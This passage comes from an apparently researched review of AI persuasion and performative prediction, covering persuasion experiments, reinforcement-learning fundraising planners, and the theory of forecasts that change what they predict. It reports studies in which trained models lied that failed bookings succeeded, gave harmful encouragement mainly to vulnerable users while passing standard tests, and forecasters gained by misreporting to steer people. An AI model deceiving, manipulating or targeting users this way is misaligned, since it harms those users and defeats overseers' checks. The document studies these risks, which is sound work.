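The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models may run out of reliable facts as they make more claims. If so, a system that also filtered out false claims might be almost as persuasive.

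Forecasting reactions was one of several ways to make the models more persuasive. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. The reward model's gain with the Llama models was nearly the same. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, training and personalisation moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

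In the first experiment, which predated the reward model, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect a month after talking with GPT-4o.

### Planning with simulated people

A reply that works well now can hurt later, for example if a fundraiser asks for money too early. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) therefore trains a system to plan whole charity appeals. At each turn, it chooses one of 27 strategies, such as praising the listener or asking for an amount. It then usually sends a message from the PersuasionForGood dataset that uses that strategy.

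The system estimates the total reward each strategy will eventually bring. It learns by comparing its estimate with

reward now + 0.99 × best estimated total from the next turn onwards

A strategy with no immediate benefit can get a high value if it makes a later request more likely to succeed. Three forecasters supply the rewards by predicting whether the listener will agree to donate, how much they will give and whether they will change their mind. Predicted agreement and donations raise the reward, and a predicted change of mind lowers it. The system also estimates the listener's personality from their latest messages.

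The forecasters were weak, explaining 15.5% of the variance in donations, 6.3% in changes of mind and 1.5% in agreement, and the last figure wasn't distinguishable from zero. Versions of the planner that used personality estimates generally earned higher rewards, but the listeners were language models and the rewards were the forecasters' own predictions. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasters' errors may carry over into the planner. The results show that the planner learned to raise predicted donations, but not that it would raise real ones.

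One way the simulation can fail is that the simulated donor starts acting as the fundraiser, as happens in their sample conversation. When the fundraiser asks how much the donor would like to give, the donor asks whether $2 would "feel comfortable" and explains how many children that would feed.

A simulated person can react to different arguments than real people do, even when it stays in character. In *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Breum, Egdal and colleagues, 2023), Llama-2 70B wrote arguments about climate change and also played a sceptic who responded to them. Arguments that expressed trust or emotional support persuaded a moderately stubborn sceptic more than half the time, while arguments based on knowledge came fourth. Human judges also found trust and support convincing, but they had a marked preference for knowledge. A system that relied on the simulated sceptic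 would therefore choose arguments based on trust and support too often. The judges only compared pairs of arguments, so the study doesn't show which ones would have changed their minds.

*PersuaRL* (2026), a system for conversations about insurance, limits what predicted reactions can influence. It uses reinforcement learning to choose which of several persuasion "experts" contribute to a reply, so with four experts it would have 16 combinations to choose from. The model that writes the reply is trained on reference replies and never directly on the reward, which leaves less room for odd wording that scores well without persuading anyone. Human evaluators also gave the system's replies better ratings. But the system still chooses experts for how well they persuade, so the restriction mainly protects against errors in the reward model and does less to protect customers from persuasion.

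### Training on an audience's choices

Developers can also use predicted reactions to select messages during training. The model then learns to write the kind of message that would have been selected, so it no longer needs a forecaster when it talks to people.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used simulated reactions to choose between sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Two open models with about eight billion parameters each wrote pairs of messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people, who explained what they thought of each message and picked a favourite. In the basic method, El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict what each simulated person had thought.

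Forecasting the audience's thoughts added little to the basic method of copying the winners. Before training, a model would win half of its contests against an identical copy. The basic method raised this to about 53% or 54%, depending on the task. Models that had also learned to predict reactions won 53% to 55%, and they won only 50% to 52% of direct contests against models trained with the basic method.

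Both versions also produced more harmful content. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the output of both models for five problems, such as misrepresented products and disinformation, after each kind of training. The rate rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. In one sales pitch, a model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Some of the relative increases were large because the starting rates were low. For example, disinformation in one model's social media posts nearly tripled, but only from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

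El and Zou tested one of the trained models on people, who preferred its sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated customers had preferred them 55.9% of the time, so the simulation predicted the average preference well in this test. However, participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, which may not match what they would actually buy.

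### Manipulation learned from user feedback

A company can get a similar signal for free from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its chatbot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn from this feedback. They had Llama 3 8B talk with simulated users, trained it on the users' ratings, and repeated this several times. Training made the model more likely to give replies like those users had approved of, without using a separate forecaster.

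In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. They liked being encouraged, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

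Most real users presumably wouldn't reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Only some users, whom the researchers described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rated harmful encouragement highly, while the others rewarded sensible advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful advice mainly to them. It did so even if the descriptions didn't say that those users were gullible.

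Personalisation made a large difference here but very little in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because the simulated users reacted in opposite ways to the same reply, while real people talking about politics reacted fairly similarly. Knowing about a person helps most with steering when the best reply for them is a bad reply for someone else.

This targeting is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users.

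The researchers tried mixing in ordinary safety training data, which helped little even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. They also tried removing conversations that GPT-4o mini flagged as harmful, which often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

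Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit vulnerable users if such users exist and their ratings are used in training, but not how many real users would respond this way. Most conversations were also only one or two turns long, and training on longer ones was too unstable to produce clearly worse behaviour.

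### When forecasting gives leverage

A system that predicts conversations well can influence them only if it also has replies that differ in their effects, an objective for choosing among them, and people who will listen. A forecaster running on old Reddit threads has none of these. A popular chatbot has the people and can easily produce the replies, so its influence depends heavily on the objective its developer chooses.

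AISI says there is currently little evidence of anyone using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. It also isn't clear that people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions outside a paid study. These are good reasons not to treat the 15.9-point figure as a forecast of what would happen in an election. They are less reassuring about companies that want more sales or better ratings, because those companies already have an audience and a reason to persuade it.

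The same method could also do good. A moderator's assistant could draft several replies to an angry user and suggest the one least likely to lead to an attack. ConvoWizard already scored people's drafts this way, but people revised the drafts themselves. A tutoring program could choose the explanation most likely to help a student solve the next problem. Zeng and colleagues' planner raises money for a children's charity, although some donors might object to a system that gives a reply a lower score if it is likely to make them reconsider donating.

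Even a system meant to help people needs a carefully chosen objective. The reply least likely to provoke an attack may be one that ends the discussion, so a moderator's assistant would need to track whether people kept talking. The quickest way to get a student through the next problem is to give them the answer, so a tutor would need to test students again later without help.

A developer could measure the effect of selection by sending a randomly chosen draft in some conversations and the top-scoring draft in the rest. The difference in average outcomes is the gain from selection. If the system makes one choice per conversation, dividing that gain by m estimates r × σ, the forecaster's leverage over that outcome. The same comparison on outcomes the system wasn't selecting for, such as the accuracy of its claims, would reveal side effects like those Hackenburg and colleagues found.

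## The mathematics of predictions that change what they predict

If people react to a forecast, it isn't obvious that any forecast can be right. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public forecasts of the economy could never be right, because if enough people believed one, they would act on it and make it wrong. He compared the problem to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man's best move depends on what he thinks the other expects.

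A made-up example shows that the problem isn't always hopeless. Suppose two people in an argument can see a forecast, and a gloomier forecast puts them more on edge. If the forecast gives a personal attack the probability p, the real probability becomes

R(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p

A forecast of 0% leads to attacks in 20% of such conversations, and a forecast of 100% leads to attacks in 60%, so both are wrong. A forecast of 33% is correct, because it leads to attacks in 33% of them. This forecast is a fixed point, the solution to p = 0.2 + 0.4p.

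### Whether a public forecast can be right

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. They studied prices, and in the same year Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which might lead voters to back the expected winner or the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

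Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a drawing of a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The diagonal from bottom left to top right marks the correct forecasts. The curve R starts on or above the diagonal, because a probability can't be less than 0%, and ends on or below it, because a probability can't be more than 100%. If R is continuous, it must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

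A correct forecast can exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters in Grunberg and Modigliani's model have to know R, including how much people will believe the forecast. In the example, if half of the conversations continued as if the forecast were 0%, R would become 0.2 + 0.2p, and the correct forecast would fall from 33% to 25%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

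The outcome can also change abruptly when the forecast crosses a threshold. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%. If distancing always prevents a wave and a wave always occurs without it, every possible forecast is wrong. Derailment alerts have the same problem, because people see either a warning or nothing.

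### From one forecast to a whole model

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences that do something instead of reporting it. Someone who says "I apologise" has thereby apologised. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning with a framework that most later work has used. It has four parts:

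- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the example, the model makes only one forecast, so θ is just p.
- z = (x, y) is a single case. Here x is the conversation so far, and y is 1 if an attack follows and 0 if it doesn't.
- D(θ), the distribution map, gives the mix of cases that results from using model θ. In the example, it is a mix in which a share 0.2 + 0.4p of the conversations end in an attack.
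- ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or penalty, for model θ on case z. With squared error, it is (y − p)².

The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

E means the average. Here θ affects both the loss and the data, whereas in ordinary machine learning the data stay the same whichever model a developer chooses.

For the example, the performative risk is the expected Brier score, which works out as

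PR(p) = (p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)) = 0.2 + 0.2p²

| Forecast shown | Attacks that follow | Squared error of the forecast | Uncertainty of the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 33% | 33% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |

The honest forecast of 33% is performatively stable because, when people see it, a third of the conversations end in an attack, and no other forecast would score better on those conversations. Showing 0% is performatively optimal because it gets the best (lowest) score. That forecast is 20 percentage points too low, but it keeps people calmer, and the outcomes of calm conversations are easier to predict.

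In symbols, the two definitions differ only in where the data come from:

stable: θ = the θ′ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ)

optimal: θ = the θ′ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ′)

A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting new data, retraining and seeing whether the model changes. Checking whether it is optimal is much harder, because the developer would have to know what would have happened under every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because a stable model never produces data that contradict it.

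The optimal forecast can also overstate the risk. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, there are two kinds of case, and predictions push each kind further in the direction it was already leaning. To apply this to conversations, suppose that 60% of tense conversations and 40% of calm ones would end in an attack if nobody reacted to forecasts. Suppose also that a forecast above 50% raises the rate by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%, and a forecast below 50% lowers it by the same fraction. The stable forecasts are then 62.5% and 37.5%, which match the resulting rates. The optimal forecasts are 66.7% and 33.3%, although the resulting rates are only 63.3% and 36.7%. Exaggerating is optimal here because it moves both rates slightly further from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

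### When retraining settles down

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model. When the model is trained to minimize squared error, the best forecast for a group of similar conversations is the share that ended in an attack. Each round of retraining therefore replaces the old forecast p with 0.2 + 0.4p. A forecast that starts at 70% falls to 48%, then 39%, 36% and 34%, approaching 33%.

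Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε (epsilon) is the most the data can change for a given change in the model. In the example it is 0.4, because raising the forecast by 10 points raises the attack rate by 4 points. γ (gamma) measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β (beta) measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, both are 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.4 in the example.

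If reactions are too strong, retraining can fail to reach a correct forecast even though one exists. Suppose 70% of conversations derail when the forecast is 55% or lower, 42% derail when it is 65% or higher, and the rate falls in a straight line in between. This curve is continuous, so it has a fixed point, at about 58.9%. But ε is 2.8, because the rate falls by 28 points as the forecast rises by 10. Retraining from a forecast of 59%, almost exactly the fixed point, gives 58.8%, 59.4%, 57.8%, 62.2% and 49.9%, and then alternates between 70% and 42%.

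Perdomo and colleagues saw both patterns when they simulated loan applicants who adjusted details such as their number of open credit lines to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these details were hard for applicants to change, but never settled when they were easy to change.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a stable model can be from an optimal one:

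distance ≤ 2Lε/γ

L is the most the loss can change when the outcome changes. For the Brier score, L is 1. In the example, the limit on the distance is 40 percentage points, and the actual distance is 33. The limit is most useful when people hardly react to forecasts.

With slightly stronger reactions, retraining leads to the forecast with the worst Brier score. If R(p) is 0.2 + 0.6p, retraining converges to 50%, which matches the resulting attack rate but has a Brier score of 0.25. Every other forecast scores better, and 0% and 100% tie for the best score of 0.20, even though a forecast of 0% leads to attacks in 20% of conversations and a forecast of 100% leads to attacks in 80%.

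### Warnings that calm people

A forecast can also work as a warning. Suppose a higher forecast makes people more careful, so that

R(p) = 0.6 − 0.4p

If the forecast starts at 0%, retraining now overshoots each time, giving 60%, 36%, 46% and 42%, but it still converges to 42.9%. Showing 44.4% gives the lowest Brier score, although attacks then occur in 42.2% of conversations. The honest forecast of 42.9% scores almost as well (0.2449 against 0.2444).

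| | Gloomy forecasts provoke people | Gloomy forecasts calm people |
|---|---|---|
| Attack probability | 0.2 + 0.4p | 0.6 − 0.4p |
| Honest forecast | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Forecast with the lowest Brier score | 0% | 44.4% |
| Forecast with the fewest attacks | 0% | 100% |

A moderator probably cares more about preventing attacks than about the Brier score. Showing 0% is best for both if forecasts provoke people. If forecasts calm people, however, showing 100% would cut the attack rate to 20% but have a Brier score of 0.80, the worst of any forecast. People would presumably also stop believing a forecast that was wrong four times out of five, so it would no longer calm them.

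Researchers disagree about how to handle a prediction's influence on people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two views that the researcher Khosrowi identified. The appraisal view holds that this influence can be a benefit, while the mitigation view holds that developers should model people's reactions and correct for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first could let values shape the model in ways that undermine its credibility and the second may deny that influence can do good.

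### Learning and steering

When a company replaces its current model φ (phi) with a new model θ, the new model can score well in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by writing Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data D:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures how well the new model predicts under current conditions, and improving it is ordinary learning. The bracketed part measures steering, the change in loss that comes from moving people to new conditions.

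Suppose a website whose forecasts provoke people currently shows the honest 33% and considers showing 0%. On its existing logs, 0% has a worse Brier score than 33% (0.333 compared with 0.222). But once people see the 0% forecast, the attack rate falls, which lowers its score by 0.133 to 0.200. A developer who tested new models only on old logs would never choose this forecast, but one who ran live experiments and kept whichever model scored best would, perhaps without realising that it scored best because it steered people.

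How much a company can gain this way depends on how strongly people react. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a company's performative power as

P = the largest value, over all available changes f, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u))

The average is over all users u, where z(u) is a user's data now, z_f(u) is what the data would be after the change f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. If we treat each conversation as a user and measure the change in its chance of an attack, the website has a power of 0.27, because changing its forecast from 33% to 100% would raise that chance from 33% to 60%. If it could change its forecast by only 10 points, its power would be 0.04.

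Hardt and colleagues proved that a company that trains on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest it could achieve. When P is zero, steering gains nothing. When P is larger, this limit can be too loose to be useful. In the example, the limit is 1.07, which is higher than any possible Brier score, while the actual gain from steering is 0.022.

They also studied where this power comes from, using a model in which people must spend effort or money to change how they look to a classifier. A company had no power unless its service was better than the alternatives, and two companies competing with equally good services had none. A company's power was greatest when it could tailor its decisions to each person. Real chatbots may not follow this pattern, since personalisation added very little in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion.

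Nobody can test every change a company might make, but the effect of any one change gives a minimum for the company's power. Hardt and colleagues suggest using studies of how users respond when a website swaps its top two search results or recommendations. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be sending the second-best draft instead of the best one.

### Calibrated forecasts can always be found

The existence proofs from 1954 required the outcome to respond continuously to the forecast, and the 2020 theorem on retraining required that response to be fairly weak. Perdomo (2025) removed both conditions in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. He proved that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if the outcome jumps when the forecast crosses a threshold.

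His standard is stricter than ordinary calibration, because forecasts have to be right on average within many groups at once. He calls it performative multicalibration and writes it as

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ a small tolerance, for every test c

Each test c picks out certain conversations or forecasts. If c is 1 for conversations about politics and 0 for all others, the forecasts for political conversations must match the outcomes y on average. These outcomes happen after people have seen the forecasts.

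One algorithm that works, called K29, comes from earlier research by Vovk and colleagues. It doesn't need to know R:

1. When a new conversation arrives, the algorithm considers every forecast it could show. For each one, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to similar conversations with similar forecasts.
2. It shows a forecast at which these errors cancel out. If there isn't one, it shows 0% or 100%, depending on the direction of the errors.
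3. It records whether an attack followed, and uses this result for later forecasts.
4. After n conversations, it stops learning. From then on, it picks one of its n earlier forecasting rules at random for each new conversation.

The error tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of conversations. For ten tests, Perdomo's formula guarantees with 95% confidence an error of at most about 0.09 after 20,000 conversations and 0.012 after a million. These are worst-case limits, so real errors might be much smaller. But the people in each conversation would need to have seen the forecast, so old transcripts wouldn't help.

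The random choice in the last step allows calibration even when no single forecast is right. In the earlier example of successful warnings, 70% of conversations derail if the forecast is below 60% and 42% if it is above. A system could choose at random to show 61% in about 37% of conversations and 59% in the rest. The average forecast and the share of conversations that derailed would then both be about 60%. But this calibration holds only when the two nearly identical forecasts are pooled. Taken separately, 70% of the conversations given 59% would derail, compared with 42% of those given 61%. Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that change smoothly with the forecast, which barely distinguish 59% from 61%.

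Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be nearly useless. In his example, the outcome follows the forecast almost exactly:

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 if p is more than 0.5

A system that randomly shows either 50% or a number just above it passes all his smooth tests. Its Brier score is about 0.25, and it explains none of the variance, since every outcome is practically a coin flip. A system that always showed 0% would be off by only one percentage point and would score 0.01. Always showing 100% would score just as well. The forecaster largely causes the unpredictability itself, because people would have behaved predictably if it had shown them a more extreme number.

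Perdomo proves that this is a general risk. Forecasts that are multicalibrated against a set of alternative models are also performatively stable against them, which means that none of the alternatives would do better on the data the forecasts produce. But some might do far better on the data that would result if they were used instead.

### Why calibration can't reveal influence

When forecasts are calibrated, outcomes look like random draws from the stated probabilities. Perdomo notes that an observer might wrongly conclude from such data that the forecaster has no influence.

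Three made-up forums illustrate why. Each shows a forecast of 33%, and on each, 33% of conversations end in an attack. For simplicity, suppose that hiding the forecast has the same effect as showing 0%.

| How people react | Attack probability | Attacks with the forecast shown | Attacks with it hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.33 | 33% | 33% |
| It provokes them | 0.2 + 0.4p | 33% | 20% |
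| It calms them | 0.47 − 0.4p | 33% | 47% |

The logs of the three forums look the same, but in every 100 conversations, the forecast causes about 13 attacks on the second forum and prevents about 13 on the third. Only the last column shows this difference, and filling it in requires hiding the forecast from some people.

Retraining can even remove evidence of influence that was there at first. Suppose the second forum trains its forecaster on conversations from before anyone saw a forecast, when 20% ended in an attack:

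| Round | Forecast shown | Attacks that follow | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 28.0% | 8.0 points |
| 2 | 28.0% | 31.2% | 3.2 points |
| 3 | 31.2% | 32.5% | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 32.5% | 33.0% | 0.5 points |

This would look like steady progress to the developers, because the forecasts get more accurate every round. Meanwhile, the forecaster has raised the attack rate from 20% to 33%. The best clue to this is the 8-point error in the first round, but the developers could easily blame it on a change in the forum's users and retrain.

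Checking calibration both before and after launch is more informative. As van Amsterdam and colleagues showed for medical models, a forecaster that is calibrated both times hasn't changed the average outcome, unless something else changed at the same time and cancelled the effect. The forecaster in the table fails this check in the first round. To run this check, a forum has to keep its original forecaster and the results from before the launch.

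### How well the theory fits real conversations

Research on performative prediction has grown quickly. Fybish and Susnjak's search in May 2025 returned 724 results, and they included 84 works in their review. Some of the newer research covers the period before a model stabilizes, when people already see its forecasts. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a way to recalibrate a model in steps that guarantees its risk stays under control throughout.

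*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that several of the framework's assumptions are unrealistic. In the original version, people can react to the model's exact parameters, but real users usually see only its forecasts. ConvoWizard's users, for example, saw little more than a colour and a short message.

A newer version, outcome performativity, assumes that each person reacts only to their own forecast. Perdomo's 2025 results rely on this assumption, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it can fail when resources are limited. If a moderator spends the evening on one thread because of its forecast, the other threads get less attention, whatever their own forecasts were.

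Outcome performativity also assumes that the forecast affects the outcome but not the information that went into the forecast. That is reasonable when each conversation gets a single forecast, but derailment forecasters make a new one after every comment. If people see the forecast made after the third comment, it can change the fourth comment, which then becomes input to the next forecast. The guarantee for the finished version of Perdomo's algorithm doesn't cover this case.

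Another assumption is that the same model always produces the same reaction, however often people have seen it before. In practice, people may take the first warning seriously and ignore the twentieth. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version of the framework, by Brown and colleagues, that allows for gradual change by making the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model:

new data = Tr(θ, previous data)

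where Tr, the transition map, takes one step at a time. The original framework describes only the situation after everyone has adapted, and doesn't specify how long that takes. Drivers may adjust to new traffic forecasts within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a bank's model works.

The biggest gap is the lack of evidence from real people. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how people responded to a series of different models. Researchers have instead used invented formulas or added simulated reactions to real data. For conversations, they could start by showing randomly chosen forecasts in similar arguments and recording how often each one led to an attack. ConvoWizard's experiment didn't record attacks, so we can't use it to work out whether R slopes up or down in a real argument.

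## Whether rewarding accuracy teaches a forecaster to steer

When people react to a forecast, the forecast with the best Brier score can be wrong. On the made-up forum where a forecast of p makes the attack rate 0.2 + 0.4p, a forecast of 0% gets the best score, although 20% of the conversations then end in an attack. Whether a real forecaster would learn to forecast 0% depends on its training as well as the scoring rule.

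### Why honesty stops paying

The Brier score penalizes small errors very little because it squares them. An error of one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to the score on average. If nobody reacts to the forecast, an honest forecast still scores best. If people do react, a small change in the forecast also changes how uncertain the outcome is, roughly in proportion to the change.

Suppose the forum lowers its honest forecast of 33.3% by one point. The attack rate falls by 0.4 points, so the forecast is now 0.6 points too low, which adds about 0.00004 to the Brier score. But the outcome has become slightly easier to predict, which takes off about 0.00135, more than 30 times as much. In general, the Brier score at an honest forecast p changes at the rate

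(strength of people's reaction) × (1 − 2p)

This is zero only if people don't react or the forecast is exactly 50%. Otherwise, a small move in one direction improves the score.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth strictly proper scoring rules in general. If people's reactions follow a curve drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it is 0% or 100%. They also limit how wrong it can be. For the Brier score and two outcomes, the limit is

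|report − resulting probability| ≤ L × |report − 50%|

where L is the most the resulting probability can change for a given change in the report. On the forum, L is 0.4, so the error can't exceed 20 points, which is exactly the error of the 0% forecast. If L were 0.05, the error would be at most 2.5 points. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little reason to misreport.

When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as its designer likes, as long as the designer knows how large L can be. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules for this, such as

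score = e^(Kp) × (y − p + 1/K)

where y is 1 if an attack happens and 0 if it doesn't, and higher is better. With K set to 40, the best report on the forum is 35%, and 34% of the conversations end in an attack.

The drawback is that this rule penalizes some mistakes far more than others. With K at 40, it penalizes the same small misreport about 900 times as much when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50%. A model trained with this rule might learn little about conversations near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such small errors has a similar problem.

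With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. If a discussion can end in agreement, silence or an attack, for example, the forecaster can change its report in a direction that doesn't affect the score an honest forecast would get. If people react to that change by becoming more predictable, misreporting raises the forecaster's score. When reactions are weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to L.

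### Three honest forecasts of a bank run

Sometimes several forecasts are honest, and the scoring rule has to choose among them. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of p leads to a run with probability

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

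The last part is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct once people have read it. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p).

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Honest? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | No | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | Yes | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | Yes | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | No | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09 (lower is better), although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably ruins it. A forecast of 60% scores worse because a run is then hard to predict. If the most pessimistic honest forecast were 95% instead of 90%, its expected score would be 0.0475, better than the safe forecast's. Rewarding accuracy therefore favours predictable outcomes, whether or not they are good.

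Allowing dishonest forecasts makes this worse. The best score of all goes to a forecast of 100%, which makes a run almost certain.

A forecaster that retrained on the results without comparing scores would end up at one of the honest forecasts. It would move towards 10% if it started below 60%, and towards 90% if it started above 60%. A conversation could work the same way if both people relax when they see a low risk of a fight and get ready for one when they see a high risk.

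### Fines for misreporting

Chan examined whether audits could keep a forecaster honest. In one version of the model, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecaster's report. An auditor may then catch and fine a misreport, and is more likely to catch larger misreports.

Suppose the true probability is 70% before a forecast is made, and the forecast moves it 30% of the way towards the number reported. Without audits, the report with the best expected Brier score is 85%. Now suppose an auditor fines the forecaster with probability d², where d is the gap between the report and the original 70%. If the fine is 1, equal to the worst possible Brier score, the best report is 74.3%. A fine of 5 lowers it to 71.1%.

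No fine brings the forecast all the way to 70%, because an auditor almost never catches a tiny misreport. Chan proves that this holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

Whether the forecaster overstates or understates its confidence depends on how people react. If a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, perhaps because supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote, the forecaster does better by sounding less confident than it is. The model also assumes that an auditor can tell how far a report was from the truth. Chan says it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

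### Which training rewards steering

These results assume that the forecaster chooses the report with the best expected score. A language model does this only if its training or design leads it to.

Training a forecaster on old transcripts doesn't teach it to steer. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* calls such training "postdictive", because the model guesses something that has already happened. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict the next word in texts that people had usually written years earlier. Since the answer is already fixed, training can't reward the model for changing it.

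With live outcomes, whether a forecaster learns to steer depends on how it is trained. An ordinary training step treats the outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. On the forum, these steps cancel out when the forecast is 33%, because a third of the conversations do end in an attack. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this kind of training leads to honest forecasts.

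In reinforcement learning, the forecaster instead tries different forecasts, and those that score well become more likely. A forecaster that tried 30% and 36% on the forum would get average Brier scores of 0.218 and 0.226, so it would move towards 30% and then lower. This could take a long time because single outcomes are noisy, and telling those two averages apart reliably would take more than 6,000 conversations with each forecast.

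Ordinary training steps can produce self-fulfilling forecasts even though they don't reward steering. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes a hypothetical case in which people secretly watch a model's forecasts of share prices. They buy when it forecasts a rise and do nothing when it forecasts a fall. Their buying makes the forecast rises come true, while the forecast falls often don't happen, so the model gradually stops forecasting falls.

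Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which steering forecasts could arise without anyone deliberately training for them:

- The model searches over possible reports and gives the one with the best expected score. On the forum, such a model would go straight to 0%.
- Developers or customers keep whichever deployed model has the best record, which favours models that make people more predictable.
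- A model trained on old data behaves differently once it knows that its forecasts can change things.
- Developers build a powerful model by some method other than gradient descent, the usual method of small corrections to a model's parameters.

The table compares the main cases.

| How the forecaster learns or chooses | Can its report change the result? | Does the process reward steering? |
|---|---|---|
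| Training on old transcripts | No | No |
| Ordinary training steps on live outcomes | Yes | No, but forecasts can become self-fulfilling |
| Reinforcement learning on live outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Selection among deployed models | Yes | Yes |
| Search over its own reports | Yes, once people see them | Yes, even if its training didn't |

Hudson also tested what happens when training does reward steering. A small neural network predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose one. Each training step accounted for how the predictions affected that choice.

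The network became very accurate about the chosen actions, partly because it had learned to push the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. When Hudson removed the network's effect on the decision-maker's choice from later training, the network steered less.

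### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether an algorithm would make its own task easier when given the chance. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the algorithm doesn't act on it.

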